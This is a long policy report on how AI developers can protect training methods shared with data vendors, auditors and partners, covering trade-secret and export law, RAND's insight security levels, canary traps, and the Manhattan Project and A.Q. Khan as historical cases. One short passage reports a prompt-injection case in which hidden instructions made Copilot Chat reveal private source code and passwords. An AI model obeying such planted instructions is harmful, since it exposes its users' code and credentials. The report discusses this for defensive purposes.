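### The legal test for a trade secret

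Trade-secret law can reach that competitor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in US courts, and nearly every state has a similar law. Information qualifies under the federal act if it meets two conditions:

1. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
2. It has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

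The owner must also show misappropriation, meaning that someone acquired the secret improperly, or disclosed or used it without consent when they knew or had reason to know that they had no right to. A competitor that buys a scoring guide with another developer's name on it has reason to know, but one that buys tasks with six sensible checks probably does not. Independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out a method from the product) are lawful.

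Trade-secret law can protect knowledge of what failed as well as what worked. Under the official commentary on the model law that most states have adopted, trade secrets can include costly research showing that a process does not work. A developer's reasons for rejecting a vendor's work could therefore count as trade secrets.

**Reasonable measures.** A developer keeps its trade-secret rights when it shares a secret with contractors who have a duty to protect it. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who tells people with no such duty loses those rights. This matters at the bottom of a long subcontracting chain, where a student who was paid 2 yuan an item may have signed nothing.

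Courts look at what the owner of a trade secret did to protect it, and the law does not demand perfect security. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, recommend using clear confidentiality agreements, limiting access to what each role requires, and collecting devices and sworn statements when people leave. Their advice is about employees. A developer could ask the same of a vendor's managers, but collecting sworn statements from thousands of freelancers who stay for a few weeks would be much harder.

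Small mistakes in handling a confidentiality agreement can weaken a company's legal protection. In 2013 Convolve lost part of a case over disk-drive technology because it had not confirmed spoken information in writing within 20 days, as its agreement required. Developers often brief vendors on calls, so they could easily make the same mistake. BladeRoom, a British designer of data centers, won $30 million from a jury after accusing the American manufacturer Emerson of using its designs. An appeals court threw out the award in 2021 and ordered a new trial because the companies' confidentiality agreement had ended after two years. The 24-month limit in the invented clause could cause a similar problem.

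Files that anyone with a link can open are a more obvious problem. A court might forgive a brief accident in which a vendor left a client's manual online this way. It would probably be less forgiving if the client knew the vendor regularly shared files like this and did not object.

Trade-secret law doesn't cover a worker's general skill and experience, even when an employer paid for the training. Otherwise people could hardly change jobs within their field. The law can protect a client's detailed grading criteria, but most of what a data worker learns on the job falls between the two.

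California, where many developers and vendors are based, voids most noncompete agreements, and its courts refuse to assume that someone who takes a similar job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. The federal act also bars judges from restricting a person's new job merely because of what that person knows.

### Recent AI cases

The strongest cases have involved copied files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working with technology companies in China, he had copied confidential material about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The case shows that American criminal law protects know-how as well as model weights. The prosecution depended heavily on records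 of what he had copied.

A claim against the company that hires someone is harder to establish. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of recruiting xAI's employees to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to amend it. The judge found that even if former employees had taken material, xAI had not described facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged them to take it or had used it.

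A developer suing over reuse by a shared vendor would face the same difficulty with less evidence, because the vendor was allowed to open the files. Scale AI's suit against Mercor, by contrast, concerned documents that an employee allegedly took with him. A developer that sues must also describe its secret precisely. A judge can keep the description out of the public record, but the other side's lawyers and expert witnesses will normally have to read it.

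American trade-secret law can reach Chinese developers. In 2024 an appeals court held that the federal trade-secret act could cover foreign sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used Motorola's secrets, because Hytera had marketed the radios in the United States. But damages can be hard to collect from a company with few American assets.

### Rules for defense suppliers

The Pentagon's sensitive information also passes down a long chain of firms, and the Pentagon sets security rules in its contracts rather than relying on each firm's judgment. Suppliers that hold controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret, must follow NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The version in use has 110 requirements, covering matters such as who can open a file and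 how long a company keeps its logs. Suppliers must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and include the same duties in any subcontract that involves the information.

For years, most Pentagon suppliers vouched for their own cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program adds checks, and the Pentagon began phasing it into new contracts in November 2025.

| CMMC level | Information the supplier holds | Requirements | Who checks |
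| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The supplier or an accredited assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information in the most sensitive programs | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, every three years |

The required level depends on what a firm receives. A subcontractor that receives only delivery dates from a Level 2 contractor needs Level 1, but one that receives the controlled drawings needs Level 2. The contractor therefore has a reason to share less, since suppliers with a higher certificate are scarcer and charge more.

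An AI developer could copy this arrangement by sorting its specifications into levels and sending the more sensitive ones only to vendors that had passed an outside assessment. An assessor would very likely have objected to Scale AI's open documents. But CMMC assessors check how a firm protects files and systems, so they would have no reason to ask whether its staff used what they learned from one client in their work for another.

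SP 800-171 and CMMC apply only to developers that take on defense contracts involving the covered information, and only to that information. Neither requires a developer to protect its training methods. A developer could hold a CMMC Level 2 certificate for its Pentagon work and still send its latest grading methods to a vendor that has not been assessed.

A companion publication, NIST SP 800-161, covers suppliers more broadly. It advises organizations to find out who their suppliers are, rank them by the harm a failure could cause, write security terms into contracts and keep checking on the suppliers afterward. Federal agencies use it to manage their own suppliers. It is voluntary for private developers unless a contract makes it binding.

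Sherman recommends a similar "know your supplier" approach for AI data. He finds that established standards already address many of the risks through access controls, monitoring and encryption. His main exceptions are poisoned training data and hidden behavior planted in a model, neither of which is a leak of know-how. If he is right, developers that want to prevent break-ins at vendors need to enforce existing standards more than they need new ones.

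### What export rules cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licenses to send advanced AI chips to China and to share the technology needed to develop or produce them. Showing controlled chip technology to a Chinese citizen in California can count as an export to China, known as a deemed export. A company that designs chips for an AI developer therefore has to consider its engineers' nationalities.

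The control list has no comparable entry specifically for methods of training language models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

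The same November rule closed part of a gap in the chip controls. Since 2009 BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could use chips abroad that it could not import. Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center supplying more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company headquartered in China or certain other places. Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 15,800 on this scale, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule covers computing power but not data vendors' work.

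Dagher says virtually no laws govern vendors' dealings with Chinese developers, which is broadly true, but there is at least one exception. American companies generally need a license to send even ordinary software to a firm on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. RL environments are software, so if Surge AI sold them to Z.ai, as SemiAnalysis believes, the legality of the sale would depend on when and how Surge delivered them.

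How a vendor delivers its product matters because BIS has historically not treated remote use of software on an American server as an export, provided that the foreign user can't download the software and receives no code or controlled technology. A vendor could therefore keep a training environment on its own American servers and let a Chinese client's model practice there. A written lesson about grading is even less like a conventional export. Alibaba is on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, but that list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself forbid a private American company from selling to Alibaba.

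The Justice Department's rules on selling data to China protect Americans' personal data. Dagher points out that they expressly exclude data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. A vendor may therefore face prosecution under these rules for selling a large set of Americans' location records, but not for selling the scoring method behind a frontier model.

Dagher wants the president to extend those rules to "AI development services". The government would forbid sales to listed Chinese developers, and vendors would have to find out who owned any other customer and what it planned to train. Public datasets would stay legal, partly to avoid a conflict with free speech. Dagher answers the objection that data is too easy to smuggle by arguing that vendors have only a handful of large customers. Whistleblowers among the vendors' many contractors could also earn 10 to 30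 percent of the penalties.

His proposal is aimed at services built to a customer's specification, so it might not apply if a vendor put what it learned from an American client into a standard package and sold it to a Chinese developer that had specified nothing. Officials would have to draft the rule carefully to cover that sale without also covering every commercial dataset.

China may adopt its own controls. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting transfers of their important training data abroad.

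### McCaul's demand

A government can also use its buying power. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reported on August 30 that Representative Michael McCaul wanted data vendors to choose between federal contracts and Chinese clients with military links. McCaul told the *New York Post* that a company that wants the government's business should not help "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI". The article named Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, none of which responded.

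McCaul's words had no legal force, and they applied only to companies on the Pentagon's list. A Chinese developer that was not on the list could remain a client. The list includes Alibaba and Baidu, and The Washington Post's *Pentagon says top Chinese internet firms Alibaba, Baidu are aiding military* (2026) had covered the Pentagon's case against those two in June.

Chinese state media objected at once. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) stressed that one of the vendors got only about 2 percent of its quarterly revenue from China. This is a weak objection, because the vendor would lose little revenue by giving up its Chinese clients. 观察者网 complained that American politicians were extending restrictions from chips to data and talent.

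The more serious objection is that the threat would work unevenly. Mercor could replace its Chinese sales fairly easily, but AfterQuery reportedly earns more from Chinese customers and would be unlikely to give that up for a small federal contract. The threat would not affect a vendor with no government work. McCaul's condition also would not stop lessons from passing between American developers.

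Congress had considered similar ideas before. House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) describes a bill, promoted while McCaul was chairman, that would have let BIS require leading American developers to make security checks before working with Chinese labs linked to the military. Three other proposals concerned Pentagon contracts:

- In December 2024, *To prohibit the Secretary of Defense from entering into information technology contracts* (2024) would have barred technology contracts with companies tied to AI research in China, with waivers for national security. The bill is now defunct.
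- In June 2025, *H.R. 3961* (2025) proposed to bar the Pentagon from buying source code from companies with certain interests in facilities in China and other named countries.
- In July 2025, a Senate amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2025) would have made AI contractors certify that none of their data came from a Chinese military company. It addressed data flowing in the opposite direction.

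The December 2024 bill came closest to what McCaul later demanded, because it would also have barred companies from Pentagon business over their work in China.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees treated the $500 million sales figure as reported, not confirmed. The committees' recommendations fall under five headings, none of which mentions data vendors. The recommendations that Bot Mutiny lists mostly concern the use of Chinese models in the United States. One, for example, is to keep them out of federal systems.

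### AI laws protect weights

The new laws on frontier AI include security duties, but legislators wrote them mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The framework need not cover how they protect training recipes. The law counts theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a vendor's loss of a scoring guide.

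New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's approach closely. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. The deadlines don't apply to leaks that neither state treats as an incident. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar structure, and from 2028 it will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year.

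The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models and the infrastructure they run on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to guard against outside attackers and insiders, and the specific measures concentrate on unreleased model parameters (weights). Some of the general measures, such as protecting networks and screening people with access, would also make methods harder to steal, but they would do little to stop a vendor from reusing what it had legitimately learned.

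The emphasis on weights makes sense for laws about immediate danger, but it leaves out the post-training techniques that a small group could use to make a public model more dangerous.

### Auditors and government reviewers

Safety laws can also increase the number of outsiders who know a developer's methods. An auditor in Illinois will need evidence that a developer follows its own framework, and some of that evidence may describe how the developer trains its models. California lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Redaction doesn't protect those secrets from an auditor who has to read the full version.

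The federal government has started to review models too. A June 2026 executive order lets it examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before release if developers agree, according to Fortune (2026). In August the administration said it had finished the framework for these reviews by its deadline but did not disclose the contents. Bot Mutiny reports that the government later withheld a seven-page version, dated July 31, from a group that had sued for the records. The public therefore can't tell whether reviewers are allowed to see training methods, or what happens to their notes.

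How much access a reviewer gets should depend on what they are checking. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid can test the model without learning how the developer trained it. A reviewer checking whether the developer protects its weights needs to see the security system, but not the training recipe. Reviewers need to see the training method only for some questions, such as whether it encourages a model to deceive its users. For those, a few named people could read the documents on the developer's premises and take away only notes that the developer had checked for secrets. If the developer and the reviewers disagreed about deleting something from the notes, a second independent reviewer could decide whether the deletion changed the conclusion.

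Legal penalties help as well. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authorization commit a crime and lose their jobs. That law does not generally cover an agency's outside contractors, so the agency would have to bind them to secrecy by contract. The AI Act also requires European authorities to keep trade secrets confidential.

Reviewers who leave for a competitor are the hardest people to restrict. A 12-month ban on working for rival developers would outlast the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models, but California courts would probably not enforce it against an auditor's employee. Developers could instead pay departing reviewers to stay on for a few months without access to new material.

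Changing auditors also increases the risk of leaks. A developer that hires a new ten-person team every year exposes its methods to 50 people over five years, compared with ten if it keeps the same team. But a long-serving team may become too friendly with the company it is supposed to check. Replacing two members a year would limit the exposure to 18 people and still give the team some fresh judgment.

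## Dividing knowledge and other security measures

Contracts and laws mostly deal with a leak after it has happened. A developer can also limit what each partner knows in the first place through compartmentalization, which means giving each person or firm only the part its work requires. With an outside firm, this comes down to six steps:

1. Decide which facts are sensitive, such as a scoring method that works unusually well.
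2. Split the work so that no partner needs all of those facts.
3. Hide the developer's name and the purpose of the work.
4. Keep the material on the developer's own systems, where partners can use it but can't easily copy it.
5. Log who opens what.
6. Close the accounts and recover the material when the contract ends.

Data vendors already do much to hide their clients' identities. 凤凰网 reports that their projects have codenames and that contracts forbid workers to reveal the client to anyone, including one another, even if they work out who it is. Under one Mercor agreement, workers may say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some workers are so afraid of breaking these rules that they replace even the codenames on public forums, where they might call a project named Raven "Poe".

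Vendors also split tasks into small pieces. One worker records a conversation, and another marks when each speaker starts and stops, to the millisecond. A man doing the second job guessed that he was helping a chatbot talk more naturally, but nobody had told him.

Logging is less reliable. A television writer working for Mercor had software on his computer that tracked his time to the second and monitored everything he did. He turned it off while he read the instructions so that he would seem to finish faster. As a result, the log didn't record the part of his work that would matter most in a leak investigation. A retail expert turned hers off and asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help with her tasks. Strict time limits had given both workers a reason to avoid the monitoring, though neither was trying to leak anything.

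Keeping files on the developer's systems doesn't stop people from looking at the screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which 91 percent of security testers' attempts to get sensitive information just by looking around succeeded. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A freelancer's screen in a café is probably at least as easy to see as an office worker's.

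### One project split among three vendors

Suppose Northgate, the invented developer from an earlier example, wants a model that can settle insurance claims. Its researchers have discovered that the model learns fastest when a third of the practice claims lack a necessary document and the model earns points for asking for that document instead of guessing. Northgate needs 6,000 practice claims. One vendor could produce them all in ten weeks for $200 each, or $1.2 million, but would have to know about the discovery.

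Northgate hires three vendors instead and assembles the results itself.

| Vendor | What it delivers | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6,000 complete claim files, with letters, bills and photographs | Some developer is training a model on insurance claims | A third of the files will lose a document |
| B | Imitation claims software, with a button for requesting documents | The tools the model will use | What the claims contain and how the scoring works |
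| C | Scoring guides for complete claims | What counts as a fair settlement | Asking for a document earns points |

Northgate's own staff then remove one document from each of 2,000 files, add the extra scoring rule and run the training. A thief who broke into all three vendors would still not have the discovery, although the button would be a clue.

Splitting the work adds to the project's cost. If three Northgate engineers spend eight weeks fitting the pieces together, at $6,000 a week each, that adds $144,000. The vendors can't test their work against one another's, so mistakes show up late. For example, a scoring guide might refer to a repair estimate that the software can't display. If such mistakes mean redoing 600 claims, that adds another $120,000. The project then costs 22 percent more and might finish several weeks late. Northgate also needs someone who knows enough about insurance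 to choose which documents to remove, and it loses any suggestions vendor C would have made about scoring the requests.

This arrangement works because the discovery is about how the pieces fit together. If Northgate had discovered a better way to write scoring guides, it would have had to explain the method to vendor C, and dividing the rest of the project would not have protected that method. The split also protects less if the vendors use the same vulnerable software or if one freelancer works for two of them.

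### RAND's expert study

The most detailed public plan for protecting AI methods comes from a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. They held a workshop in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten in San Francisco and ten who filled in worksheets remotely. They also interviewed eight experts for about 45 minutes each and searched the literature for real cases.

They listed 44 routes by which an attacker could get an insight, in nine categories:

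- running unauthorized code
- stealing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- finding a way around that system
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence, such as bribery or planting a job candidate
- spying on networks, screens or conversations
- getting physical access to devices
- attacks through suppliers

Thirty-eight of the routes came from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones include former employees and elicitation, in which a spy draws out information through apparently innocent conversation.

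The experts judged whether each route was feasible for attackers at five levels of capability. The weakest attacker is one person with a few days, $1,000 and no special access. Several routes seemed feasible even for that person: exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees, tricking staff and tampering with widely used software. Tampering with hardware seemed much harder for weak attackers because it requires physical access or connections to a manufacturer.

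Known incidents at partners support some of these ratings. An intruder got into Mercor through altered software, Scale AI left documents open to anyone with the link, and Together AI's coding agent published a credential. These cases show that the routes work, but not how often attackers use them.

### Five levels of protection

RAND matches its five classes of attacker with five insight security levels (ISLs). Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and builds on a corresponding level for protecting model weights.

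| Level | Attacker | Measures most relevant to partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that specifically cover methods |
| ISL2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing; secure channels; formal exit procedures for contractors |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments with their own confidentiality agreements; monitored transfers; no personal devices; checks on outside software |
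| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million, often working for a state | Individually marked copies; no AI coding assistants that send data to outside vendors; remote work only from approved offices |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | Separate supply channels for different compartments; no remote work; government clearance or similar vetting |

RAND illustrates the levels with the earlier example of the researcher whose colleague pasted a whole training recipe into a shared channel. At ISL1, which RAND labels "current best practice", the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee can still open the recipe.

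At ISL2, the head of the recipe team gives an employee on another team only a summary of the recipe, because that is all she needs. A developer could easily do the same with a vendor. At ISL3, someone with access to the recipe writes the summary and sends it through a monitored channel, where the first transfer between the two teams sets off an alert. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and each team's files have their own encryption keys, so an intruder who controlled every server her team used still couldn't read the recipe. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people deliver the summary to her team in person on a storage device.

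RAND wrote these measures for developers' own organizations, and some would be very hard to apply to a large data vendor. ISL3 bars personal devices from any work involving a protected insight, but freelancers typically use their own computers. Buying a $1,000 laptop for each of 4,000 freelancers would cost $4 million, twice as much as paying each of them $50 an hour for ten hours' work. A developer that wanted ISL3 protection for a scoring method would probably have to give it only to a small permanent team instead of the freelancers.

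Separate supply channels increase the number of partners but reduce how much each one holds. At ISL5, a developer might use different cloud providers, manufacturers and other vendors for different compartments, so that a break-in at one supplier exposes only one compartment. If security were judged by the number of partners, this developer would look less secure than a rival that gave everything to one firm.

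The levels rest on experts' judgment, and nobody has measured how many leaks each level prevents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adjusted the levels partly by comparing the experts' ratings of attackers with their ratings of defenses, both of which are opinions. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. RAND's report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix contains only the compartmentalization scenarios, so outsiders can't tell how closely the experts agreed. RAND lists four of the 20 experts under security engineering and four under security leadership, but only one under supply-chain attacks and one under AI research.

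RAND describes the levels as a rough calibration tool rather than a standard, which seems right. They are more useful as a list of weaknesses to look for than as evidence that an ISL3 company leaks less than an ISL2 company.

### Canary traps

Some measures help a developer trace a leak rather than prevent it. In a canary trap, each recipient gets a slightly different version of a document. If a copy leaks, the developer can tell from the differences whose it was. Dragos used the same principle when it gave each of its planted secrets to a single AI provider.

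A few small differences in wording are enough to give each person in a large group a unique copy. If a scoring guide has 12 places where either of two phrases would do, such as "at least three" or "three or more", it can have 2¹², or 4,096, versions, enough for every freelancer on a project the size of Stagecraft. Two freelancers who compared their copies would find about six differences, and they could mix those phrases to disguise the source of a leak. But the leaked version would still match both copies in the other six places, so the developer could narrow its suspects from 4,096 to about 64.

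Anyone who rewrites the guide in their own words removes these marks. RAND suggests changing the content as well, for example by slightly altering a training recipe or a setting. Such a change can remain after rewording, but a partner who follows the altered recipe might get worse results. The developer therefore has to alter details that hardly matter, such as the order of two independent steps.

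An unusual detail could also help in court. In the earlier spreadsheet example, finding the client's six checks in a competitor's tasks raised the chance of reuse only from 20 to 53 percent. Suppose the client had also asked for a harmless but odd seventh check that only 1 percent of vendors would choose independently. If all seven turned up, and a vendor that reused the method would copy them all 90 percent of the time, the chance of reuse would be:

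(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 96%

The trap works only if the developer sees the leaked version, which is unlikely if a rival uses it privately. The marks also show only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. If an intruder stole a vendor's copy, the marks would point to the vendor, even if nobody there had done anything wrong.

### AI assistants that cross compartments

A developer's internal AI assistant can accidentally undo these divisions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about coding assistants that can search a company's entire codebase. If a contractor asks why a training run keeps failing, the assistant might answer using a file that the contractor isn't allowed to open. This can happen even when the file's access controls work, because the assistant has wider permissions than the contractor.

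If an AI assistant looks up files when someone asks a question, the developer can limit the search to files that person is allowed to read. That won't help if the developer trained the assistant on restricted files, because the model may reveal their contents to any user. RAND advises developers at ISL2 to review such training and to keep the resulting model within the same security boundary as the files. A developer with many compartments might therefore need several assistants, each trained on fewer files than a single shared assistant would be.

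An attacker can also exploit an assistant's access. In 2025, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and passwords from a user's private projects. The risk is larger when outsiders have company accounts. An embedded evaluator with access comparable to an employee's could presumably use the same assistants.

### The Manhattan Project

Nobody has tested RAND's levels on an AI developer, but older secret programs offer some evidence about compartmentalization. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and had thousands of contractors.

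National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, describes how the US Army divided the work. People could see classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and then only as much as they needed. Where possible, they worked in small teams that could not discuss one another's work. The Army applied the same idea to its suppliers:

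- It divided the blueprints for its plants so that each person learned as little as possible about the whole.
- It told firms not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place.
- It split orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide what they were for.
- It inspected how contractors stored documents and hired people, and checked their filings with the stock-market regulator for accidental disclosures.
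- When a contract ended, it made sure that the contractor returned classified papers or protected them adequately.

Most workers didn't know what their plant was making. At one plant, officials gave them a plausible but false explanation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) draws on a declassified volume of the project's history, which counts more than 1,500 cases where information still reached unauthorized people. Most of these leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943, security agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

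That is about one case for every 87 people employed at the peak, although the rate per worker was lower because many workers left and were replaced. One in 87 is far higher than the rates Grimes estimated for conspiracies, which covered only leaks that made a secret public. The Manhattan Project suggests that small leaks are common even under strict rules and that most do little damage.

The damaging leaks from the Manhattan Project went to the Soviet Union, then an American ally, which had sources in laboratories at Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos. Investigators found no sign of German spying on the project. Security agents discovered the Soviet sources at Berkeley and Chicago during the war, but they learned about the spying at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, only in the late summer of 1945, after the war had ended.

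Klaus Fuchs, the most important of these spies, was a physicist who came to the United States with a British team, so in this report's terms he worked for a partner. David Greenglass was an American soldier stationed at the laboratory. Both had permission to be there. Fuchs could also learn much beyond his own task, because J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, let its scientists discuss the bomb as a whole at regular meetings.

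Dividing knowledge therefore gave little protection where people had to put the pieces together. For an AI developer, that place is its own research team and any evaluators who work beside it. A data worker who sees one task is more like a supplier of raw materials.

Oppenheimer's own case shows why organizations make exceptions to strict security rules. A security officer suspected that he still had Communist connections and listed replacing him as one option. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared without delay because he was "absolutely essential". Oppenheimer proved an effective director, but any organization in a hurry will be tempted to make the same argument for people who turn out to be worse choices.

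### What secrecy cost the scientists

Compartmentalization was the most unpopular part of the Manhattan Project's security. In June 1943, the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed to exchange only information that would help both. The agreement named who could take part and listed forbidden subjects. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller both worried that the laboratories weren't communicating enough.

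Leo Szilard, another physicist, told Congress after the war that the scientists had failed to see how to make enough uranium 235 because the relevant facts were kept in different compartments. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying the policy meant working "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck later conceded the Army had to be strict, but called the wasted talent and time a "stiff price" for secrecy.

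Groves thought the opposite. He called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and said it made the work more efficient by keeping scientists focused on their own jobs. Both men had reason to be biased, since Groves had enforced the policy and Szilard hated it, and neither could rerun the project without it. But if secrecy delayed an AI developer by about 18 months, the delay would be more than twice as long as American models' average lead over Chinese ones, which has been seven months.

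### Khan and Urenco

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got nuclear secrets from a subcontractor that did not enforce the rules. In 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a uranium-enrichment consortium set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Urenco's centrifuges spin uranium gas to produce fuel for power stations, but the same technology can make material for bombs.

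Urenco's rules required a committee of the three governments to approve any foreigner with access to secret designs. According to Albright's *Peddling Peril*, FDO avoided this review by estimating that Khan would see only less sensitive information, so his application never reached the committee. His clearance covered low-level Dutch material but not British or German designs. According to Carnegie Endowment (2005), he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting work. He had no clearance for the plant, but he went there many times with his employers' consent.

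Khan spoke German as well as Dutch, and in 1974 FDO asked him to help translate a backlog of German documents. *Part 1* (2021), which summarizes a British government file on the affair, reports that he spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. He did part of his work in a building known as the "brain box", where scores of secret designs were kept together. He could also take documents home, and FDO even accepted his offer to have his wife translate some of them, though she had no clearance.

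FDO's motives were ordinary. It needed a metallurgist and later a translator, and Khan was friendly and good at his job. A data vendor that is short of lawyers two days before a deadline faces the same temptation to give someone a file from another project.

Urenco's designs helped to expose A.Q. Khan. In August 1975, a Pakistani official asked a company for a type of electrical converter that another firm had developed specifically for Urenco. That autumn, the Pakistani embassy in Brussels sent a French company an order that closely matched one of the Dutch centrifuge program's reports. These details worked like accidental canary traps, since hardly anyone outside the program would have known to ask for them.

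The response came too late. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, and he left for Pakistan in December 1975. The Dutch economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, had seen him mainly as a commercial threat and decided not to have him arrested immediately. From Pakistan, Khan kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information. In June 1979, a British member of Parliament asked whether Urenco properly supervised the work it gave to outside laboratories. The British minister replied only that the Dutch were investigating, according to Hansard (1979), the official record of debates.

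The Dutch radio program Argos (2005) revealed that the secret report on that investigation had concluded Khan could have collected everything FDO knew about centrifuges. Khan also took the names of Urenco's suppliers, which he later called "an invaluable asset" because Pakistan's own industry couldn't make the parts. Partners' names can therefore be valuable know-how. A rival that learned which small firm had built a developer's best RL environments could hire that firm.

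The British file is inconsistent about Khan's clearance level and records no grounds for suspicion before 1975, whereas Carnegie Endowment says Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he started. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence, but the verdict was later overturned, according to Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. Whichever account is right, Urenco had adequate written rules but let a subcontractor decide who needed to know what.

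Both programs are famous partly because their secrets got out, so they can't show how often compartmentalization fails. Their secrets also stayed useful for longer than most AI methods are likely to. Inspectors in Iran found an enrichment program based on Urenco's designs almost three decades after Khan left the Netherlands. An AI developer therefore has less reason to accept the same restrictions.

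### Are stricter measures worth the cost?

RAND's experts agreed that protecting insights requires compartmentalization, that insiders and human spying are among the main dangers, and that the measures in ISL1 and ISL2 are ordinary good practice. Beyond that, their views depended partly on their backgrounds. Some cybersecurity experts doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against foreign states.

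The sharpest disagreement was about whether the protection justified the disruption to productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. ISL5 can mean restricted travel, on-site housing and no exceptions to the rules even when systems fail. It also bars people in the most sensitive compartments from working in others, which is especially awkward in AI because researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

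Whether stricter compartments help a developer stay ahead depends on how much of its lead they protect and how much they slow its research. Suppose that leaks shorten a developer's lead by one month each year and that stricter compartments would prevent half of that loss. The developer would be worse off if the compartments slowed its research by more than about 4 percent, because it would then lose more than the half month it saved. If leaks shortened its lead by four months a year, it could accept a slowdown of up to about 17 percent. Nobody has published either the lead lost to leaks or the slowdown for a frontier developer, so the experts could not settle the question. The calculation also leaves out safety. A government might want strict protection for a method that could help someone build a weapon, even if the protection made the developer less competitive.

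### What developers do now

Frontier developers say much more about protecting weights than about protecting methods. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits can stop someone from copying the weights, because the files are so large, but they would hardly slow the theft of a one-page training recipe.

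According to press reports from 2025, OpenAI employees working on o1, the company's first reasoning model, had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. That rule goes somewhat beyond the informal need-to-know sharing of ISL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers already have most of the measures in the two lowest levels, but they did not audit any companies.

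Visible practice restricts some partners much more than others. Codenames and withheld client names mainly restrict data workers, who know little to begin with. Embedded evaluators get much wider access because they can't judge a developer's research from a summary.
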